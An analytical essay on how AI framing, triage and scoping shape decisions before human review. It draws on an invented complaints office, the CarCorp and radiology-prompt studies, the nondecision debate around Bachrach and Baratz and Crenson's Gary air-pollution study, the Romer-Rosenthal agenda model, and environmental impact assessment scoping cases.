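# How AI framing, triage and scoping settle outcomes before human review

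## How a decision can be settled before anyone reviews it

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with decisions usually keep a person responsible for the result, such as a caseworker who approves a benefit or a doctor who signs a report. Before that person's review begins, someone or something has already defined the question, selected the evidence and picked the cases that deserve attention. When an AI system makes these upstream choices, the reviewer can carefully examine everything that arrives and still not know what is missing.

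### An invented complaints office

Suppose a consumer-protection agency receives 10,000 complaints a year and has the staff to read 1,000. An AI system sorts the complaints, and an official reviews the ones it forwards.

The agency first tells the system that a complaint has merit if a company broke a written rule. This is framing, which means defining the problem and what would count as a good answer. The agency also has the system read the complaint form and its attachments, but not the company's past record. This is scoping, or deciding which effects, options and evidence to examine and which to leave out. The system then scores every complaint and forwards the top 1,000. This is triage, which means sorting cases so that some get human attention and others get less or none. The other 9,000 complaints form the discard pile, which includes any cases, documents or options that an earlier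 choice keeps from the reviewer.

The official becomes involved only at formal review, the stage at which an organisation officially asks a named person or body to approve, reject or change a result. The official upholds or dismisses each of the 1,000 complaints. The other 9,000 people get the same outcome as a dismissal, but no official has read their complaints.

Now suppose that 400 of the 10,000 complaints have merit, and that 300 of those 400 are among the 1,000 the system forwards. Recall is the share of the cases that matter which a filter passes on, so the triage has a recall of 300 out of 400, or 75%. The official is good at the job and recognises 95% of the valid complaints on the desk, which makes 285. Of the 400 people who deserved to win, 285 do, or 71%. In general:

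overall recall = triage recall × reviewer recall

or here, 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.7125. Reviewer recall counts only the cases that reach the reviewer, and the formula assumes that a discarded case has no other way back. Since reviewer recall cannot exceed 100%, a perfect official would bring the total to 75% and no further.

The agency could therefore easily spend its effort in the wrong place. If the official made no mistakes, the agency would catch 15 more valid complaints. If it instead raised the recall of the triage from 75% to 90% and kept the same official, it would catch 57 more. But an auditor rereading the official's files would find only the 15 mistakes, because the 100 valid complaints in the discard pile are mixed with 8,900 others that nobody opens. People would have to check a random sample of the pile to estimate how many valid complaints it contains. Extra filters make the loss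 worse because their recalls multiply. If each of three filters in a row passes on 90% of the valid complaints it receives, only 73% get through all three.

An error of framing is worse, because the agency's calculation does not show it. The figure of 400 came from the agency's own definition of merit. Suppose companies cheated another 200 people in ways that no written rule covers, and none of their complaints succeeds. A better definition would include these people, so the agency would have helped 285 out of 600, fewer than half, but its own calculation would still give 71%. Checking a sample of the discarded complaints would not reveal the error either if the checkers apply the same definition.

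### Choosing what to predict

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), a study of commercial data science, is the standard source for the point that such a definition is a choice about values. Passi and Barocas argued that whether a project is fair often depends as much on what the model predicts as on how well it predicts it. They called turning a loose goal into something predictable "problem formulation". For instance, an employer may want to hire "good" sales staff. Because sales figures are easy to monitor and whether an applicant is personable is hard to measure, the task becomes predicting sales.

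They listed several ways in which this choice can disadvantage a group. The quality the employer picks may be unevenly spread across the population, or harder to predict for some people than for others. The records of it may also be less accurate for some people. For example, when police data are used to measure crime, arrests reflect where the police look as well as what people do. This last case resembles the complaints office. If a model's training and test data contain the same wrong labels, the test measures how well the model reproduces those labels and does not show where the model is wrong.

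Their main evidence came from six months of fieldwork in 2017, when one of the two worked as a data scientist at a large US company. A subsidiary, which they called CarCorp, sold car dealers leads, which were the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A manager there asked for better "quality" leads. The team took a quality lead to be someone a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team used credit scores instead. According to market analysis and office wisdom, a score over 500 made approval much more likely, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

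Each step was a reasonable response to the available data, but together the steps changed the policy. The original plan would have sent nearly everyone to the dealer most likely to lend to them, whereas under the final plan people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas found that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of this change and made its choices mostly because of cost and missing data. No borrower lost a loan as a result, because the models could barely separate people near the threshold and the company halted the project. The case is therefore good evidence of how a definition drifts, but it can't show how much harm results.

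Later research suggests that the CarCorp team was not unusual. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found them building prediction targets out of whatever data they had. A familiar example is using the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. The data scientists weighed a target's validity against its simplicity, predictability, reusability and cost. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two software toolkits that help data scientists before the target is fixed. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how often a poor target gets through, but they suggest that choosing the target is more than a formality.

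With general-purpose language models, an upstream choice may take only one line of instruction. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 constructed radiology cases in text form. Each contained a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest that compresses the lung and heart). When asked for all significant findings, the four models tested reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

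The models were therefore able to report what they omitted, and a doctor who read only the nodule report would have found no wrong sentence to correct. The size of the effect is uncertain because the cases were artificial, other language models did the grading (with spot checks by Shin), and stronger models have since replaced these four. Across a wider set of seven models, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one flagship model mostly kept reporting hazards whatever the instruction. Still, the experiment shows that the wording of a task can make a system leave out information it would otherwise have supplied.

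### Why this is not automation bias

Discussions of human oversight often centre on automation bias, which is a different problem. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act describes it as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on an AI system's output. The reviewer sees a recommendation and trusts it when they should not.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experimenters simulated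 the AI product and made it wrong unusually often, so these are not error rates for real clinics.

In every one of those cases the radiologist had the mammogram, so a more sceptical reader could have read it correctly. In the complaints office, however sceptical the official was about the complaints that arrived, the 100 valid ones in the discard pile would stay there. In the formula, automation bias lowers reviewer recall, and poor triage lowers the other factor. Teaching reviewers to distrust recommendations can reduce only the loss from automation bias.

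The line between the two blurs when the missing material is within the reviewer's reach. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, recounts flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, even when they had the information to check. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety engineering. Engineers who start from an AI-written list of hazards for a care robot can still think of others, but the list can shape what they count as a hazard. If it covers collisions and mechanical failure, they may give less thought to how a person with dementia would behave around the machine. Siddique calls this "scope framing" and distinguishes it from the habit of spending one's time checking the list instead of looking beyond it. The mechanism seems plausible to me for work under time pressure,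 but the paper is theoretical and does not test it. Its figure of 60 to 70% of effort going to checking is also an estimate, not a measurement.

### What "human in the loop" usually means

The usual answer to worries about AI decisions is to keep a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define this as an approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase to separate traditions. In aviation the human was there to prevent accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to supply data for further training. The phrase now covers all of these roles, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, consider it too vague to reassure anyone. They would rather know where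 the people are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. The complaints office has a human in the loop by almost any definition, but its weakness lies in what that person can see.

Most oversight schemes concentrate on output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These abilities all apply while the system is in use. An official who had all of them would still have only 1,000 complaints to review. The article does also call for overseers to understand the system's limitations, though, which could include its recall, and Article 14 is only one of several requirements for such systems.

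Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, found that the most common safeguard offered for high-stakes uses in policing is a person who reviews or approves outputs before anyone acts on them. They point out that a summary can mislead by leaving out evidence even if every statement in it is true, and that a routine-looking triage of crime reports could push a whole category of crime down the queue. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the human often enters only at the end of the process, after the objectives and trade-offs have been set. That is an opinion piece, but its argument fits the text of the law and the police guidance.

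Some oversight does reach framing and scoping. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose several layers of oversight. One involves correcting individual outputs as they appear. Another involves monitoring results over time and can include retraining the system or redesigning the task, which would allow someone to reopen a framing choice. Practice can also be better than the theory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, so they kept part of the framing and scoping. Checking finished work was still the form of oversight they discussed most. As expert users, they also had far more control over their tools than a complaints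 official is likely to have, and 12 of them worked at the researchers' own company.

### What counts against the worry

Upstream choices are unavoidable, and the alternative to a flawed triage may be much worse. If the official in the example read 1,000 complaints picked at random, about 40 would have merit and the official would uphold 38. With the AI system, the official upholds 285. Anyone who objects to the 71% has to propose an alternative. Shin concedes the same point about medicine, saying that a system that never left out anything critical would have to examine every input for everything, and that no deployed system can do that without drawbacks.

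Sometimes there is no neutral choice for the machine to depart from. Passi and Barocas did not conclude that CarCorp's first plan was the fair one. Matching people to willing dealers would have given more borrowers a chance but also preserved any prejudices the dealers already had. A cut-off at 500 might have led dealers to consider people they had previously passed over.

Some upstream choices do little or no harm, such as filtering out duplicate complaints. If the agency keeps what it filters out, tells people the status of their cases and lets them ask for a second look, a sorting mistake may cause a delay of only a few weeks, though that is a long time for somebody facing eviction. Omissions can also be easy to fix. In a small test of 24 scenarios, Shin used a separate AI check that asked an open question about each case, and it recovered every finding the first answer had left out.

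People also narrow what gets considered. Shin cites an earlier experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. A fair test of an AI sorter would therefore compare it with the clerks it replaces, not with a reader who misses nothing. One difference is scale, since, as Relins and Birks note, automation can apply a single flaw to many people at once, whereas clerks at least make different mistakes. But officials and companies kept grievances away from decision-makers long before software sorted them, and political scientists call the power to do this the second face of power.

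## Air pollution in Gary, Indiana: studying issues that never reach a decision

The study of agenda control grew out of a dispute about how to find out who runs a city. In the early 1950s the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-placed people in Atlanta who had power there, and concluded that a small elite did. The political scientist Robert Dahl wanted better evidence than reputation, so for *Who Governs?* (1961) he studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin explains in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl looked in three areas of city politics (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations) for the people who got proposals adopted or blocked other people's.

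The names differed from one area to the next, and Dahl concluded that no single group ran the city, a view known as pluralism. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, notes that Dahl also counted 231 "Social Notables" and 238 "Economic Notables" in New Haven, with only 24 people in both groups. The method is very attractive because a researcher can check every step, since a contested decision leaves a proposal, a dispute and a winner.

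### What Bachrach and Baratz added

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl's method covers only disputes that reach a decision. A group that can stop a proposal from being considered wins without appearing in the record. Bachrach and Baratz were not defending Hunter, and Stone (2006) describes their article as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined nondecision-making as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. This produces a nondecision, in which a demand is stifled or screened out before it reaches those who could decide on it. A nondecision differs from a decision not to act. Dahl's method would detect a council's decision to vote down a smoke ordinance, but if nobody drafts the ordinance because everyone knows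 it would fail, there is no decision to detect.

They took the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, meaning the values, rules and routines of an institution that favour some issues and groups over others. They wanted researchers to begin by identifying the dominant values and rules of a place, then ask who gains and who loses from them, and study how the people who gain keep issues out. Only then would researchers turn to the contested decisions with which Dahl had begun. A researcher who starts with three prominent disputes samples only from issues that reached the local agenda, much like the auditor in the complaints office who rereads only the official's files.

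Bachrach and Baratz illustrated the idea with "Springdale", the small town in Vidich and Bensman's *Small Town in Mass Society*. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders came from the professions. Although nobody had turned the administrators down, Bachrach and Baratz thought the town's leaders were still keeping the grievances from being raised, perhaps "indirectly and unconsciously".

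Dahl's own material shows how hard such silence is to interpret. A citizens' commission that included prominent businessmen never objected to the urban renewal plans of New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee. Dahl took this as one sign among many that business did not control the programme. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike. Either way, the record would show no objections. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had already named the general problem the "rule of anticipated reactions": people adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept. Wolfinger, who had observed Lee and his aides directly, thought other evidence settled the matter, since by the early 1960s people in New Haven regarded the commission as under the mayor's control. So it is sometimes possible to explain why nobody objected, but only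 with evidence from outside the record of decisions.

### Gary and East Chicago

*The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (Crenson, 1971) is the best-known attempt to study nondecisions in the field. Dirty air suited the purpose well because people can see and smell it, it harms nearly everyone in a town, and hardly anyone wants it for its own sake, so if a badly polluted city does not discuss its air, that needs explaining.

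Crenson asked why Gary, Indiana, adopted pollution controls years later than neighbouring East Chicago. Both cities depended on steel and had filthy air, but East Chicago's mills belonged to several companies. Gary was a company town, which U.S. Steel built after 1906 around what became the country's largest integrated steel complex (Greer, 1974, *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*).

U.S. Steel had done little to cause the delay. According to Crenson, the company's reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the subject of regulation, so it did not have to campaign against it. When others did raise the subject, the company remained noncommittal. A researcher using Dahl's method would have found no proposal that U.S. Steel vetoed, and so no sign of its influence.

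Crenson therefore had to infer the influence from a comparison. Showing that U.S. Steel kept pollution off the agenda requires an estimate of what Gary would have done without the company, and East Chicago provides one. The two cities had the same industry and a similar pollution problem, so if East Chicago acted much earlier, some other difference between them probably explains Gary's delay. An obvious candidate is that a single employer dominated Gary. The mechanism would be anticipated reactions, in which local leaders avoid the subject because they expect trouble from the company, and the company never has to make a threat.

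Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not. Crenson thought that this mattered too, and a comparison of two cities cannot separate the two causes. He also compared 51 cities, and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. This comparison uses Hunter's method of asking people who is powerful, but with better reason, because here the reputation is the supposed cause. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, admired the ingenuity of this part but complained that it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". The complaint is fair if the aim is to understand a community, but comparing 51 cities in little detail is more useful for separating causes than comparing two in depth.

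Greer's research on Gary's water is a separate test of the mechanism, with mixed results. The Gary Works had been the largest single polluter of Lake Michigan for decades, yet when the federal government held a conference on the lake's pollution in 1965, Gary's mayor testified without mentioning the plant's discharges. Water pollution did not become an issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967. He promised an ordinance and a new agency to enforce it, but did nothing about either after he won. Greer found the kind of fear that Crenson's argument requires, a "tacit fear" at City Hall of any avoidable controversy with U.S. Steel, partly because officials thought that pressure might drive the company out of Gary.

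But Greer gives several other reasons for the inaction. Hatcher lacked a majority on the council in his first term and did not control the Board of Health for three years. Officials knew little about what was happening to the river. The pollution also did less harm to Gary than to its neighbours, because the currents carried it towards Chicago's water supply while Gary drew its water from three miles out in the lake. And Hatcher's administration did make serious efforts against U.S. Steel's air pollution, so fear of the company cannot by itself explain why the city left water pollution alone.

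Elsewhere in the region, companies did make threats, though quietly. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an acting chief of air pollution control who was dealing with a smelting plant in 1969. Weigand said that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and the rules would go unenforced. A persistent researcher could find out about such a call, but the company's influence is harder to detect when officials have learned to expect the call and nobody needs to make it.

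### Can anyone observe a non-event?

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that a nondecision can't be studied because it is something that did not happen. They conceded in 1963 that the nondecision itself is invisible, but argued that researchers can study the process because they can see both the grievance and the rules and values that work against it.

Wolfinger argued that the concept of nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life, needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and supports no sensible conclusion about who has power even when the data exist. He also noted that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. That claim was nearly out of date when published, since Crenson's book came out the same year.

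His detailed criticisms are harder to dismiss. In 1970 Bachrach and Baratz had redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger pointed out that on this definition the decision-maker makes a nondecision every time he wins. The concept also doesn't exclude much. Bachrach and Baratz's examples from Baltimore included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even a business association's support for racial integration, on the grounds that it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided.

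Silence also has innocent explanations. Wolfinger cited the economist Mancur Olson's argument that staying out of a collective campaign can be rational, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to the result. People would have this reason to keep quiet about clean air even if no steel company were involved. Powerful people may keep quiet too. Wolfinger described a study of Seattle in which most of the supposedly dominant businessmen favoured a law restricting union power but were afraid to say so publicly, and the measure failed. Anticipated reactions can also put an issue on the agenda as well as keep it off. In Springdale itself, when a local club built up enough support for a proposal, the village board gave way to avoid facing rival candidates.

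Comparing places is the best way to observe issues that never reach a decision, and one of Wolfinger's own footnotes mentions a similar suggestion. If similar towns with similar grievances take up an issue at different times, researchers can measure the difference. The same reasoning supports checking a random sample of discarded items, which can show that something is missing but not whether anyone meant to remove it.

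That second question was Debnam's main concern. He argued that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control, in which someone deliberately keeps a demand from being heard, with a general mobilization of bias, in which the ordinary rules have that effect. Covert control is aimed at particular people, while the ordinary rules may work against anybody, including the people in charge. Debnam thought deliberate inaction was a proper subject for the study of power, and that the existing method of analysing decisions could deal with it.

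Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, accusing Debnam of contradicting himself by saying both that ordinary methods could observe these acts and that they were non-events nobody could observe. They had a point, but it doesn't remove the distinction. If an official is burying complaints, the remedy is to investigate the official, but when a sorting rule drops complaints with missing attachments, there may be no culprit, and somebody has to examine the rule.

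In their reply, Bachrach and Baratz also conceded that their idea of interests was probably too narrow for places where nobody seems to disagree, even privately. They credited the criticism to Crenson and to Steven Lukes, whose *Power: A Radical View* (1974) describes three dimensions of power. Dahl studied the first, which is who wins open disputes, and Bachrach and Baratz added the second, the power to keep disputes off the agenda. The third is the power to shape what people want, so that they have no grievance to suppress. This idea recognizes that contented silence may itself be a product of power, but it requires the researcher to claim to know people's real interests better than they do. Baldwin shows how much this matters in Gary. In arguing that steelworkers were accepting harm, Lukes repeatedly assumed that they would not lose their jobs if the air were made cleaner, but whether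 they would was the central question. The risk was real. In the 1970s Time reported that U.S. Steel had shut an old Gary mill because, the company said, it could not yet control the fumes, which put 2,500 jobs at risk in a city with unemployment near 15%. In 2005 Lukes accepted that people have several interests and that these can conflict.

### A proposal the reviewer can only accept or reject

The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal modeled agenda control mathematically in 1978. In their model, officials want a larger budget than the voters do, and they put a single figure to a vote. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. The officials still get much of what they want, even though the voters make the final decision.

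Suppose the budget lies on a scale from 0 to 100. The reviewer would ideally choose 50, and judges any other figure only by its distance from 50. The proposer would ideally choose 90. If the reviewer says no, the budget stays at the status quo of 20, which is 30 points from the reviewer's ideal. The reviewer will therefore accept anything no more than 30 points away, which means anything from 20 to 80. The proposer knows this and offers 80. (At exactly 80 the reviewer is indifferent, and the model assumes a yes.)

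When the status quo is below the reviewer's ideal, the general rule is:

highest acceptable offer = 2 × reviewer's ideal − status quo

The proposer offers this figure, or the proposer's own ideal if that is lower. Changing only the status quo gives these results:

| Status quo | What the reviewer accepts | What the proposer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 95 | offers 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | offers 80 | 80 |
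| 45 | 45 to 55 | offers 55 | 55 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | offers nothing | 70 |

The worse the status quo is for the reviewer, the more the proposer can get. When the status quo is 5, the proposer gets everything it wants. When it is 45, the reviewer loses little by refusing, so the proposer gains only ten points. The veto has some effect in the second row too, since it brings the proposer down from 90 to 80. But 80 is as far from 50 as the status quo of 20, so the reviewer is no better off. Because the reviewer approves the proposal in every case, an observer who only counted approvals would conclude that it had agreed freely each time.

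If the reviewer may amend the proposal, the result in the first three rows is 50. In the last row, at 70, the reviewer would like to lower the figure, but every change the reviewer would accept is worse for the proposer than no change. The proposer therefore sends nothing, and the reviewer has nothing to amend. This is a simple example of a nondecision. A reviewer in that position needs a way to open the question without waiting for a proposal.

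The model assumes an unrealistically well-informed reviewer. Suppose the status quo is 20 but the proposer convinces the reviewer that it is 10. The reviewer will now accept 90, which is 40 points from the ideal, when refusing would have left the budget only 30 points away. The veto then gives no protection, since the proposer would have chosen 90 without it. But the model is too pessimistic in covering only one round. A reviewer who deals with the same proposer every year might refuse 80 and put up with 20 for a while in the hope of a better offer.

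In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives a real example that resembles the model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a protocol from Apple and Google. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. A health authority could use the protocol or do without it, but could not reopen the choice between privacy and public health. Lazar objects that the companies lacked the authority to make that choice for everyone, but does not say that they chose wrongly.

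### Can software hold this power?

Apple and Google had reasons for their choice, and the proposer in the model wants 90. But a system that sorts complaints has no preferences, as far as anyone knows, and doesn't benefit when a complaint fails. Whether it can still have power over the people whose complaints it sorts depends partly on how power is defined.

Several accounts of power require a purpose or a gain. Dahl first defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can "get" B to do something B would not otherwise do. Lukes thought this broad enough to include accidents. Baldwin disagrees, because in ordinary English getting someone to do something implies meaning to. Dahl later explicitly tied influence to A's preferences. Lukes came to require that power serve the interests of whoever holds it, which Baldwin considers a mistake. On that definition, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet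 Union would be hard to analyse as an exercise of power, since it was a disaster for Hitler. If power requires purpose or gain, the complaints system has no power, and any power belongs to the people who built it or chose to use it.

Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition is narrower still. For them, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B gives in for fear of a penalty, so B must know what A wants. In their example, a sentry who shouts an order at a deaf man has no power over him at that moment. A reviewer who does not know that a case is missing is in much the same position as the deaf man. They classed hiding a demand from the person it affects as manipulation, which they treated as a form of force. But if a filter drops cases and nobody is hiding anything, only their term "mobilization of bias" fits.

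Structural accounts of power do not need a culprit. As Lazar summarises the idea, a social structure is a network of roles, incentives, norms and shared beliefs that makes certain outcomes more likely for certain people. Because we would say that a person had power if their decision had the same effects, some theorists conclude that structures have power too. Lazar prefers to reserve the word for agents, since other concepts can describe how structures affect people's prospects, but adds that understanding agents' power requires knowing which structures give it to them. U.S. Steel, for example, was an agent whose power over Gary's City Hall came from the city's dependence on a single employer.

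Lazar then asks whether a computer system could be one of these agents. If it applies rules that people wrote, or if people effectively control it, it is a tool and those people hold the power. Lazar gives the example of Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS system for predicting reoffending. Its head's preference for one definition of fairness affects thousands of cases. But a system may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for effective control. By Lazar's rough test, a system holds power if it can substantially affect someone, it could have done otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. It need not be conscious or morally responsible.

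In that essay, Lazar calls chatbots built on language models "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. Lazar (2024) is more cautious in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, which holds that a person's relation to a bot can still be reduced to relations with the people who design or deploy it, although generative AI may change this. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns power and the other social relations, but they suggest different views of who is answerable.

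For the complaints system, the cautious view seems right. The agency holds the power because it can change the definition of merit, raise the number of cases forwarded or switch the system off. Whether that power is "effective" is harder to settle, since an agency that never reviews the discarded complaints can correct the system but doesn't know when to do so. This ignorance is better seen as a failure to supervise power the agency still has than as a transfer of that power, and the responsibility that comes with it, to the software.

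Intent still affects how much a reviewer loses. Suppose a tool with no aim proposed figures at random between 20 and 80 in the budget example. The reviewer would accept all of them and end up, on average, 15 points from the ideal, half the 30-point loss when the proposer wants 90. But real systems rarely err at random. A system trained towards a convenient target, such as the credit score at CarCorp, will tend to miss in the same direction each time, so its effect may be hard to tell from that of a proposer with a motive.

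The reviewer needs much the same protection in either case: a chance to see what was left out, change the proposal and add a question that nobody has raised. Environmental impact assessment gives outsiders some of this protection by making the choice of what to study a separate step that they can contest before the study begins.

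## Environmental impact assessment: who decides what gets studied

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects, which an authority must consider before approving the project. The practice began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, and gradually spread to other countries.

Environmental impact assessment usually begins with screening, in which the authority decides whether a project needs a study. In scoping, it decides which effects and alternatives the study will cover. Specialists then do the study, the public may get to comment, and an official approves or rejects the project. Screening is a kind of triage, and scoping depends on framing, because nobody can list the alternatives to a project without first stating what the project is for.

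According to the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), US law now has three levels of review:

| Level | When an agency uses it | Limits | Public comment the statute requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effects | No detailed study, unless there are extraordinary circumstances | None |
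| Environmental assessment | Significant effects are unlikely or uncertain | One year | None |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency expects significant effects | Two years; 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects | On the notice announcing the study |

Under NEPA, an agency that finds a project would cause serious harm may still approve it, provided it has considered the harm. Opponents therefore tend to argue in court about what the study left out.

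Scoping was a reaction to studies that covered too much. Mulvihill, a Canadian professor of environmental studies, explains in *Scoping* that assessors in the first decade often studied "everything under the sun" and sent officials enormous reports that left them no better informed. Mulvihill distinguishes closed scoping, which narrows the questions and limits public input, from open scoping, which invites many people's views early enough to redefine the problem. Regulators can rule out open scoping in advance by writing narrow terms of reference.

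Mulvihill thinks that scoping has mostly narrowed assessments, though this is an experienced scholar's judgement rather than a count. Some narrowing is unavoidable, because every study has to leave out remote effects. One reader of the article pointed out, for example, that storing more drinking water for an Australian city could affect hunger in Africa through farm prices.

### A reservoir in southern Illinois

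In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the US Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam Sugar Creek. The new lake would supply the city and a neighbouring rural water district that served 15,000 customers. It would also flood about 1.5 square miles of wetlands, woods and farmland along what the Corps called one of the last free-flowing streams in the area.

The Corps did a short assessment in 1991 and found no significant impact, so it saw no need for a full impact statement. Landowners and the Sierra Club sued, and a federal judge ordered one. The judge also noticed that the Corps had never asked why the city and the district had to share a single source of water. The full statement came out in 1995 but still compared only single-source options. When the Corps reissued the permit in 1996, the landowners went back to court.

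In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge Cudahy (1997) wrote for the appeals court that an agency must answer three questions in order: what the project is for, what the reasonable alternatives are given that purpose, and how closely to study each one. A mistake in the first answer carries through to the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four possible water sources. If the city and the district must share one, there are four plans to compare. If each can use any source, there are 4 × 4 = 16, including the four shared ones. Requiring a "single source" removes twelve plans before anyone has estimated a cost.

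The Corps left at least one real alternative unstudied this way. Marion could have connected its treatment plant to an existing Rend Lake pipeline seven miles away, instead of drawing on Sugar Creek twelve miles away, and left the water district to find its own supply. Cudahy accepted that a shared source was "maybe, even probably" the better answer, but neither the Corps nor the public could know because the Corps had assumed it without checking. The court ordered the permit vacated.

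The Corps had never explicitly written down the single-source purpose, so the lower court had to infer it. A public hearing and more than a thousand written comments did not change that purpose. Comments may have been more useful for correcting facts. The Corps had wrongly assumed that Rend Lake was unavailable and learned otherwise after another round of comments on the final statement.

The Corps argued that Marion was the applicant, so Marion's definition of the project had to stand. The argument has some merit, since the Corps cannot make a city build a pipeline it does not want. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had sided with that view in an earlier case. But Cudahy's court held that an agency must look at the general goal, which here was more water, and treat an applicant's account of its own needs with some scepticism. The error was corrected so late that, eight years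 after applying, the city had neither a dam nor any other new supply.

### How British practitioners scoped

Under regulations made in 1999, developers in Britain could, but did not have to, ask the local planning authority for a scoping opinion, a formal written statement of what the study should cover. The authority had five weeks to consult the developer and certain public bodies, such as the Environment Agency, and then had to put the opinion on the public record. If it missed the deadline, the developer could ask central government to decide instead.

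*EIA scoping in England and Wales*, a 2006 article from Oxford Brookes University, still described scoping as "a poorly understood and under-researched component of EIA". Snell and Cowell (2006), in *Scoping in environmental impact assessment*, reported what 27 practitioners said about it. Eight (six consultants and two people from planning authorities) gave long interviews. The other 19 (twelve consultants and seven planning officers) answered a questionnaire sent to 74 people.

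None of the 27 thought it important to consult the public during scoping, and most thought it neither desirable nor practical. They said it was too early because designs were still changing. They also expected the public to misunderstand the exercise and use it to object to the project. One planning officer worried that early consultation would give community groups time to prepare and "create more opposition". That fear is reasonable for a developer, but it is an odd reason for a public authority to exclude people.

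Behaviour matched these opinions. In a larger survey by Becker and Wood (2003), which Snell and Cowell cite, 15% of planning authorities reported consulting the public at this stage, as did 4% of the official consultees and a third of consultancies. The public's comments rarely had much effect on the scope. About 8% of planning authorities did not consult the Environment Agency, although the regulations required them to.

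The experts' lack of confidence about scoping weakens the case for leaving it to them. One planning officer recalled telling a superior that a scoping opinion was due, and the superior asking what one looked like. The officer searched the official guidance for a good example and found none. When Snell and Cowell approached six regional offices of two prominent official bodies, five declined to take part, saying they lacked the expertise.

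### Long lists and missing effects

Although the practitioners kept the public out, they mostly described awkward topics being kept in. A consultant told Snell and Cowell about sending a planning authority a table of issues, some marked for study and others for exclusion, with reasons. The authority moved every tick from the "scoped-out" column to the "scoped-in" column and returned the table as its formal opinion.

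The practitioners attribute this to fear of lawsuits. If an objector can show that a study missed something the regulations mention, a court may cancel the permission, whereas an unnecessary chapter only takes time and money, mostly the developer's. So nervous authorities include everything, as do developers who fear losing their permission.

But this caution led people to study the topics already named in regulations, guidance and earlier studies, rather than to look for unusual risks. One consultant described a "standard list of ten different topics", including noise, air quality and landscape. Assessments tended to leave out effects that were new, indirect or cumulative (small in each project but serious in total). Another consultant found it hard to persuade clients to fund work on climate change, because they saw no direct link to their own site and did not see why they should pay for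 a problem that other developments shared.

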